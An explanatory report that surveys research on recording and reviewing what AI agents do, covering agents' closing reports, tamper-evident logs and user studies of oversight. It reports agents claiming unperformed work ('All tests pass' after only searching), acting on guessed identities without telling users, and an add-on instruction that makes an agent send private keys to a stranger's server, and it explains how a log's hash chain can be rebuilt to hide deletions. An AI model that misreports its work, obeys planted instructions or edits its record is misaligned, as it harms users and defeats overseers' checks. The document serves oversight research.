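Bad runs produced nearly the same kind of report as good ones. When programmers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than when they kept the code. A user therefore can't tell that something went wrong just because a report leaves out many actions.

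Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work. Their index is

```
repair = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|
```

LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that two records share in the same order, and |report| is the number of actions in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and test it. It reads the file twice and edits it but never tests it, then reports that it edited and tested it. The plan contains both reported actions (2/2) and the log contains only one (1/2), so the index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

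In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly 0, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). This is partly because of the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be positive. The definitions don't force the index above zero in the other sessions, but the median was positive where agents departed most from their plans.

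The researchers had a model judge whether the log supported each statement that simple matching couldn't find there, then checked 99 of these judgments by hand. The model accepted 67% of the statements and the human reader only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how often reports contain false statements.

In two cases, an agent claimed an outcome without taking the action that would have produced it. One wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files. The other reported that it had created a proposal to change the code, but its log contained no command that would create one. All the sessions involved programming, so agents' reports on office tasks may differ.

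### Agents seldom mention a guess

An agent may also act on a guess without telling the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem much like the one with the two members called Maria Lopez. In one of their 16 tasks, the user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations fit that name. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned and ran each agent 80 times under each condition. The table shows how often agents cancelled or otherwise acted without asking.

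| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| The first of two, with a note that the total is two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The three newest models opened the second record whenever the search included it in its count, and then asked the user. When a second record existed but nothing pointed to it, they acted almost as often as when there was only one record.

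A smaller test measured whether agents told the user about the other match. The researchers told 13 of the earlier agents that the action was reversible and gave them a tool to restore the record. By the study's standard, an agent could then act first, as long as it told the user about the other match while she could still object. Twelve agents acted when the search counted a second record. Eleven of them told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The scoring was lenient, since a message could count as disclosure if it contained a word like "another". The newest models didn't take this test, so it's unknown how often they would tell the user.

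In a further experiment, the researchers gave two customers of an online shop the same name and postcode. Thirteen earlier agents handled 87 tasks each, while another model played one of the customers. When the lookup returned only the other customer's account, the agents changed it in 23% to 26% of conversations, and in 18% to 19% they did so without first questioning whether it was the right account. Two of the newest models made the same mistake in about one conversation in five.

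A better closing report would not have helped in these cases, because the agent had no reason to doubt the account. The harness's log would also look normal, because it would show a successful change to an existing account. The user could catch the error only if the history showed something she would recognise as wrong, such as an order she never placed.

### Linking a claim to its evidence

Users can check some claims against the log, but this is slow when the log is long. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that maps each claim in a session to the work behind it.

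1. LEDGER saves the session's transcript and extracts a record of each message, tool call and result.
2. A second model groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots become separate items.
3. The model groups the units into phases, such as inspecting, executing, validating and making a claim.
4. It adds labelled links between them. "Produces" connects an action to a file, "supports" connects evidence to a claim, and "checked by" connects a result to the test that examined it.

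The reviewer starts from a statement in the closing message and follows the links back to the original records. In one of two case studies, GPT-5.5 added a function to a software library and tested it. It then found that the function mishandled missing items, fixed this and ran a second test. The closing message mentioned one passing run, but the map showed which test had covered which behaviour.

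For the treasurer, "I've sent the reminders" would have "supports" links to 12 replies from Gmail. It would have no "checked by" link, because nobody checked whether the reminders arrived. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend marking outcome claims when the log contains no action that verified them, and a map like this would make such claims easy to find.

The links can be wrong because a model infers them, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records one click away and call the map an aid to review. They did not test the map with users. It also can't show anything that is missing from the transcript, which is a serious limit when one logged command starts a program that does many things.

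### Recording the agent from outside

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by recording at the operating-system level. A program makes a system call, a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server. AgentSpy runs the agent in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Without needing the agent's cooperation, it records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and of every program the agent starts.

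In one example, someone has modified an add-on for checking citations by adding an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes stored data. The script sends the user's private keys to a stranger's server, then performs the expected check. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an unknown server.

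To test AgentSpy, the researchers hid five kinds of attack in add-ons and ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. They chose a model known from earlier work to be easy to attack, and it carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert whenever a program reads a private key. It detected 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

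In all four missed attacks, a script had added a malicious address to a project's settings, and a later command could send the user's code there. Nothing had left the computer yet, and the change was inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. An action history should list such a change even though it triggers no alarm, because the change remains after the run.

AgentSpy also found odd behaviour in successful runs. In a separate experiment with three models, Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. In 16 of them (18%), the agent had done something unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant online service.

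This method would help the treasurer less. Google stores her membership sheet, so system calls would show connections to Google's servers but presumably not which rows the agent deleted. The software has to query the storage service to find that out. When an agent runs on its maker's computers, only the maker can monitor it there, so the treasurer has to trust the maker not to change the record later.

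### How a hash chain reveals edits

A hash chain makes later changes to a record visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. *halo-record*, an open-source tool by Brian Kuan, stores each agent action as one record that includes the fingerprint of the record before it:

```
fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(contents of record n + fingerprint of record n−1)
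```

SHA-256 is a standard method of computing fingerprints. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 64 zeros in place of the previous record's fingerprint. Three records from the treasurer's run could look like this, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Record | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:04. Deleted three rows | 0000 | 7c1e |
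| 2 | 19:07. Opened the sheet to anyone with the link | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 19:08. Scheduled a weekly reminder | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose somebody changes record 2 to "Opened the sheet to 12 members". Its fingerprint becomes e35f, which no longer matches the b94a stored in the chain. If the person replaces that stored fingerprint too, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still contains b94a as its previous fingerprint. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch, because record 3 then follows a record whose fingerprint is 7c1e instead of b94a.

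But a person who controls the whole file can repair the chain. After deleting record 2, she puts 7c1e into record 3 and calculates a new fingerprint for it, say 91ac. The two remaining records now pass every check. She needs no password, because anyone can do the calculation. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that a vendor could delete an embarrassing day's records this way and leave the file consistent.

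An outside witness, someone the vendor doesn't control, makes such a repair visible by regularly storing the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the witness stored "3 records, 20d7" at 19:10, a chain with two records and the fingerprint 91ac can't be the original. The witness never sees what the records contain. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, so he benefits if customers think they need a witness.

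### Actions that nobody recorded

A witness only partly solves the problem of missing records. It can't detect a change that somebody makes before its next visit, or an action that the software never recorded. If the agent's software had never recorded the sharing of the sheet, the witness would have stored "2 records", and everything would have matched. The documentation of *halo-record* describes the witness as the remedy for incomplete records, but the witness can only show that somebody has removed or changed records it already counted.

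Other designs handle missing entries differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly does not aim for a complete history and only protects the events it receives. *HANSARD* (2026) numbers the entries for each channel it monitors, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This does not cover channels that nobody monitors.

The most direct way to check a history is to compare it with a second record of the same events. In *Hearsay* (2026), a process that the harness can't control logs everything the harness sends to the model and receives back. A program then compares this log with the harness's record. If something appears only in the outside log, the harness omitted it, and anything found only in the harness's record was invented or rewritten. The comparison has to be automatic, because readers who were given the outside log answered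 questions no better than before. The outside log includes the agent's own words, so it can prove what the agent wrote but not that it was true.

A product for home users could similarly compare the agent's log with records from the services the agent used. If Google Drive shows that the treasurer's account opened the sheet at 19:07 and the agent's log has no such entry, either she opened it herself or the log is incomplete. The history could include a question for her about whether she opened it.

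### The privacy cost of a full history

The records that make a history reliable also make it sensitive. LEDGER keeps an unaltered copy of the whole transcript, and AgentSpy records the name of every file a program opened. The treasurer's history could contain the names, addresses and balances of 86 members who never agreed to let an agent be used. A full history would also keep a copy of any data the agent wrongly disclosed. In the online shop that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues simulated, when the lookup returned the account of another person with the same name, agents revealed that person's data in about 92% of conversations.

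The maker must first decide who can read the history. The treasurer needs access to all of it, but a technician who helps her with the mail add-on needs only a few entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and lets the owner disclose them one at a time. The agent should not be able to edit the history. It probably shouldn't have unrestricted read access either, since a malicious web page could trick it into sending the history to someone.

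The next decision is what to leave out of the history. *halo-record* never stores the original inputs of an action, only their fingerprints and a redacted summary. Help Net Security reports that the redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data. This would probably catch a card number, but not a note that a member has lost his job and can't pay. Fingerprints can also reveal short, predictable values. Unless the software mixes in a secret before hashing, someone who suspects a particular phone number can calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one.

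Redaction also conflicts with undo, because the software can't restore Maria Lopez's row from a fingerprint. The maker should protect the saved rows more strictly than the log and delete them when the undo period ends.

Deleting old contents would normally break a hash chain, because its fingerprints depend on them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, calculates the chain from a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents and records the erasure, and the chain still passes its checks. In November, the treasurer's history could still show that the agent had deleted three rows, but no longer whose they were.

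### Labels for the reliability of an entry

The treasurer doesn't need to learn about fingerprints or system calls, but she should know where each piece of information came from. *halo-record* already tags every record with how the software collected it. A product could translate such tags into a few plain labels.

| Label | Use it when | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the agent | Only the agent's words support it | "The rows were duplicates" | Whether it is true |
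| Recorded by the agent's software | The log contains the action and a reply | "Gmail accepted 12 reminders" | Whether they arrived |
| Confirmed by Google Drive at 19:09 | The service's own record shows it | "Anyone with the link can open the sheet" | Whether someone has changed it since |
| Records disagree | Two sources conflict | "The agent reported 12 reminders. Your Sent folder contains 11" | Which source is right |
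| Not checked | No available record covers it | "The add-on may have read other emails" | Whether it happened |

Each fact in an entry should have its own label, because one entry often combines several sources. The sheet's version history can confirm that three rows are gone, but not why the agent deleted them. "Confirmed" should mean that the agent couldn't have written the evidence itself, which rules out a file where the agent noted that it had sent the reminders.

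Products should avoid the word "tamper-proof", because a lay user could easily take it to mean that the entries are true. A hash chain protects a false entry from changes just as it protects a correct one. "Nobody has changed this history since 19:10" is more accurate, provided that an outside witness supports it.

Like risk marks, the history needs a note on what it covers, such as "Includes your Gmail and Google Drive. Does not include what the add-on's maker does with your mail."

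The halo-record documentation doesn't report whether readers understand its tags. Plain labels could also mislead, because a user might take "confirmed" to mean that the action was right. Google can confirm that the agent deleted Maria Lopez's row, but the treasurer has to recognise that it was the wrong Maria Lopez.

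## Do people find mistakes and risks when they read a history?

The treasurer could miss that the agent deleted a row for Maria Lopez, even if the history recorded it correctly. Only tests with people can show how often that happens. Researchers have run several small ones, with mixed results. Better displays helped people a great deal to work out what an agent had done. Similar displays made little difference to how well people judged whether the agent's answer was right, although they often made people more confident.

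### Small errors in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

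In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. They could change its plan or take over the browser, so each result came from a person and an agent working together.

| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that was not in the cart |
| Collect all tuna appetisers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 | In most cases, the agent did not scroll to the appetiser section |
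| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's price that it could not find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The aquarium task shows that people can notice an error and still fail to correct it. The agent estimated the child's price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

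Whether some results were wrong depended on the standard used. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Another person received five of six recipes and considered that good enough. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else, so strict marking does not explain the number of wrong results.

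Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed odd. They would have no reason to open it if an error produced a plausible price.

### A reasonable process can hide a wrong step

For their next study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand and kept the full trace available beside them.

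- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to the relevant screenshots.
- The requirements list ticked off each condition that a correct answer had to meet. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether the results of finished runs were right or wrong. They could also answer that they had too little information.

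| Display | Correct judgements of wrong results | Correct judgements of right results | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct answers out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the requirements list may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. People also spent over two minutes longer per task with that list, which may have helped. The ranking is therefore tentative, but participants' explanations of their answers make it more believable.

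People who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the aquarium question, a flowchart might show that the agent looked up the prices of single tickets, multiplied them by four visits and subtracted the cost of the passes. These steps are sensible, but the error is within one of them, where the agent couldn't find a price and estimated it.

An agent can choose the right steps and carry one out badly, so a sensible method is weak evidence of a correct result. Sabouri and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, who found that users are also easily misled before a run by plans that are plausible but flawed.

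Evidence on the screen can also give people false confidence. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted a wrong result because the display showed supporting evidence for everything they could think of. Others missed screenshots but believed they had checked thoroughly.

The treasurer could make this mistake with a timeline that reads "Found members with the same name. Removed the duplicates. Sent reminders." All three steps sound right. She would be more likely to notice the error if she saw the deleted row beside the one the agent kept.

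Still, a display can't leave out the process altogether, because people also used it to find errors. One participant saw from the sequence of steps that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A flowchart can reveal a missing step, even if it hides that another was done badly. Participants turned to the full trace eight times with the requirements list, which showed the least of the process, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One of them found that the list broke up the context.

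Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions. They also wanted to know what it had looked for but not found. One participant ranked the requirements list first for this reason. To them, the other two displays made the result seem more certain than the evidence justified.

### Faster checks, but no more errors found

The team then combined the requirements list with the full trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unclear whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement to see the highlighted passage or screenshot used as evidence.

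Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

The researchers report effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

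| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | about −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all tasks | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
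| Confidence when people accepted a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide. The one for correct judgements is consistent with the display making people noticeably worse or helping them a lot. Only the last interval excludes zero, and only barely.

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct answers out of 48 (37 instead of 35). The published averages for each group of answers show that people wrongly rejected two correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the new display, which accounts for the difference. In this sample, people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, but they did so about 40 seconds faster with the new one.

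The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. When people accepted a result in the ordinary trace, their average confidence was 5.0 if the result was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped to tell right results from wrong ones. The comparison rests on only 11 wrongly accepted results per display, so it needs repeating.

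Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks misled people. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. A product that did this would present the agent's claims as if somebody had checked them.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found a similar pattern with a different display, *HANSEL*. It picks out the web pages an agent's answer depends on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant passages highlighted. If the agent chose the wrong filter, the user can change it there and see the new result.

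The selection matters because people don't need most of a trace to check the answer. The researchers went through 96 recorded runs, in which agents took 12 steps and visited five pages on average. They judged that a person would need only about 25% of the steps and 42% of the pages.

Fourteen people from a university tried HANSEL, half of them from computing and engineering. Each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a display of the agent's answer and its sources. The full list of steps was available with both. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks, and participants had to submit the right answer, which meant correcting errors as well as noticing them.

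| Measure | Answer and sources | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Time, correctly answered tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

People were clearly faster and more confident with HANSEL. The improvement in accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people gave 19 correct answers out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 out of 28 without it. The study was too small to rule out an effect on accuracy, since it had 56 answers per display and would have needed around 500 to reliably detect a true improvement of this size.

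Participants felt a bigger difference than the scores show. They rated HANSEL 4.0 out of 5 for helping them identify problems in the agent's answer, and the other display 2.6.

Session recordings show why people were faster with HANSEL. With the sources alone, they often opened a browser and repeated the agent's searches, whereas with HANSEL they finished half of the correctly answered tasks without leaving the display. But some people only checked that the agent had taken the actions they expected. In one task, the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. It had correctly chosen the student filter and sorted by price, so someone who checked only those two actions would have missed the mistake.

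HANSEL's selection can also mislead. It included 86% of the pages that the researchers considered relevant, so a user who trusts the selection can't discover errors on the other 14%.

People dealt correctly with only 54% to 68% of the wrong results, in both studies and with every display. They had been asked to check, knew that someone was watching, and had several minutes for each task.

### More side effects found with AgentTrace

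A history has to show side effects as well as wrong answers, and only one of these evaluations tested that directly. Peng and Li showed their AgentTrace mockup to 12 people, some technically experienced and some less so. Each person viewed three invented runs, both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified text log.

The agent completed its task in each run but also did something worth checking. In one run, it got a programming project working but also edited a settings file that loads whenever someone opens a command window. In another, it installed a skill that downloaded extra software and gave the agent more power than the task needed. In the third, it automated a small service and left behind a background process and an open port, a channel through which other programs can connect to the computer.

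| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Recovery plan, scored from 0 to 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Self-rated calibration of trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

With the summary and log, participants usually noticed installed packages but missed the edited settings, open ports and background services. When Peng and Li asked participants how they would clean up, the answers were vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, participants more often named the file, package or scheduled task that needed attention. They found the timeline, the summary of lasting changes and the permission history most useful.

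These gains are much larger than those in the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies, and they concern what a non-expert needs from a history. However, the study's design doesn't show what caused them.

The two displays may not have contained the same facts. Peng and Li don't specify whether the simplified log mentioned everything the questions were about. If it left out the open port, nobody could have found the port there. The result would then show that people need the information, but not that they need these five views. A company could provide the missing information by adding a line to its existing summary.

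Warning marks may also have shown participants some of the answers. AgentTrace can highlight risky actions such as opening a port or editing the command window's settings, and the researchers planted actions of these kinds. If the mockup highlighted them, participants only had to read the marks. A real product would have to detect the risks itself, and the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested did this poorly. Participants also never used the mockup with an incomplete log or an agent that misreported its work.

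Every participant saw each run twice, once in each display, so they already knew something about it the second time. Peng and Li varied the order so that neither display always came second. But someone who had learned about the open port from AgentTrace could remember it when they reached the log, which would make the log look better than it is. The repetition could therefore have hidden part of AgentTrace's benefit or exaggerated it. Comparing only first viewings would avoid this problem, but Peng and Li don't report that comparison.

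The score for risky actions counts how many of the planted ones a participant found. Peng and Li don't mention a penalty for naming harmless ones, so a participant who named every action as risky could have scored 5 out of 5. Being that suspicious during an ordinary week of using an agent would be exhausting.

The trust result is the weakest. Measuring calibration requires comparing participants' trust in runs that deserve it with their trust in runs that don't, but all three of these runs contained something questionable. The result also relies on participants' ratings of their own ability to judge, and the studies of Magentic-UI and HANSEL show that such ratings can rise a good deal while accuracy hardly changes.

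The published statistics also don't quite fit together. Peng and Li appear to have used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two scores. They report a p-value of 0.003 for the factual questions, but with 12 people, their result (W = 70.5) corresponds to about 0.01 in the usual two-sided version of the test. Even at 0.01, a difference like this would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the discrepancy doesn't justify dismissing the finding, but it is a reason to want the raw data.

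### Taking part while the agent works

Sabouri and colleagues tested involving people during the run rather than after it. Their spreadsheet agent, Pista, works in steps, and the user can correct each one. The baseline agent made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 did one task with each agent. Twelve were graduate students and the others worked in financial analytics. Each task had five parts, such as building a price formula or removing duplicate entries.

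| Measure | Baseline agent | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 50% | 53% |
| Problems detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points made when explaining what the agent did | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Average length of an instruction | 28 words | 13 words |

People understood more of what Pista had done. They covered more of its steps and formulas in their explanations (p = 0.015) and could correct it with much shorter instructions.

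The evidence that participants caught more errors is weak. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems found, and that number includes problems the tool pointed out. They also don't report how many problems there were to find, so the number missed is unknown. The spreadsheets were about equally good.

Participation doesn't prevent overreliance. One participant trusted Pista more because they could inspect each step, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

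Other research suggests that the timing of oversight does more to prevent harm than to help users repair it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for computer-use agents, which found that the strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. Their one-sentence summary gives no sample size or other figures, so it is weak evidence. If the result holds, a product that involves users earlier would still have to help them correct problems afterwards.

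Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they combine four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the developers in these interviews reviewed results with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reading the full trace. If experienced developers only spot-check, a history for non-experts has to put the important facts where readers will see them at a glance.

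### Why the results differ

The four evaluations asked people to do different things and compared the new displays with different alternatives.

| Display | What people had to do | What they used otherwise | Effect on finding problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI with linked requirements | Judge whether an answer was right | The full trace with screenshots, and the web | 13 of 24 wrong results recognised with either display |
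| HANSEL | Judge an answer and correct it | Sources, the full list of steps, and the web | 19 of 28 wrong answers corrected instead of 17 |
| Pista | Complete a spreadsheet with the agent | An agent that worked alone and wrote a summary | 2.12 problems detected per session instead of 1.75 |
| AgentTrace | Find risky actions and lasting changes | A chat summary and a simplified log | 3.8 of 5 risky actions found instead of 2.1 |

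The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. A good record of the run contains the answer to whether an agent opened a port, and a good display makes that answer easy to find. AgentGUI, the cartoon office from Zhao and colleagues, also raised scores on factual questions about the run. But a record can include every step the agent took and still lack the right price, which a reader would need to check whether a family saves money with aquarium passes.

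A history should help the treasurer more with the sharing problem than with the mistaken reminder. If it shows that the sheet is open to anyone with the link, she can see the problem without further evidence. But to recognise that Tom Becker should not have received a reminder, she has to know or look up something about him.

How much a history helps also depends on how else people can check the agent's work. In the Magentic-UI and HANSEL studies, people could always open a browser and redo the task themselves, and many did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in accuracy between their two displays. A person who would otherwise read only a chat summary has much more to gain from a history. Many users get such a summary today, so AgentTrace's comparison is in one respect more realistic, provided its log was a fair example.

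None of the studies focused on non-experts. The participants were technology employees, students, analysts and, in Peng and Li's study, an unspecified mix. A clear display might help non-experts more than these groups because they can't use the raw trace instead, or it might help them less because a clear line about an open port doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a port is. We can't tell from the existing results which effect is larger.

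The tests also made people more alert than they would be at home. In the studies of Magentic-UI's last display and HANSEL, half of the results were wrong, and participants knew that their job was to look for errors. If an agent makes a serious mistake only once a month, its user gets used to finding nothing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight is most critical in rare events and situations that demand skill, which are also what automation leaves people least prepared for. Attention can fade within a single task as well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study in which four software engineers engaged less and less with their coding assistant's output as the task went on. People would therefore probably do worse in everyday use than the 54% to 68% they achieved in the laboratory.

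### Getting people to check

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and the HANSEL team (Zhang and colleagues) both suggest reducing overreliance through cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's output. For example, a program can have users enter their own judgement before it shows the AI's. Users who have already committed to an answer will notice a disagreement they might otherwise have missed. Neither team has tested cognitive forcing with an agent's history.

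The main reason to expect a more demanding history to work is Buçinca and colleagues' result for AI advice. But people in that research preferred the less demanding interfaces, so a company that chose its history design by customer satisfaction would probably choose the wrong one.

The method also needs adapting, because an agent has already acted by the time the user opens the history. The software could ask the treasurer what she expects before it shows her what happened, for example "How many members did you want to remove?" If she answers "none" or "two", the three deleted rows stand out. The question works because it draws on information that she has and the agent lacks. She could only guess the answer to a question like "Did the agent configure the add-on correctly?"

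People would soon start dismissing such questions if they appeared after every run. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse or that affect many people, and to ask about one thing at a time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people skip checks that seem like too much work. If so, making checks easier is a gentler remedy. Studies of Magentic-UI and HANSEL only partly support this. Both systems made checking faster, but people didn't clearly use the time they saved to find more errors. This may be because participants in a laboratory have to check anyway. At home, easier checks might help mainly by getting more people to check at all, which neither study could measure.

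Adding explanations is a less promising way to help. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which extra explanations took up people's time without improving their decisions. They propose that a display should flag uncertain steps and the kinds of claims that agents often get wrong. A display can also show where evidence is missing. In one of the runs they examined, an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum, and noted that it was answering from its own knowledge. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for this answer, so readers would be less likely to think it was supported than if they saw only a confident paragraph.

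By the same reasoning, showing the green ticks only for facts that something other than the agent has confirmed should remove one source of false confidence, though neither team tested this.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists two further options for organisations: having a second person review consequential actions, and monitoring how well the oversight works. An employer could monitor oversight by planting errors in practice runs and counting how many its staff catch, much as Anthropic did when it put dangerous commands into its testers' permission prompts. A maker of home products could run the same test with volunteers before release. It should not plant errors in customers' real histories, because a customer who finds one invented entry has good reason to doubt all the others.
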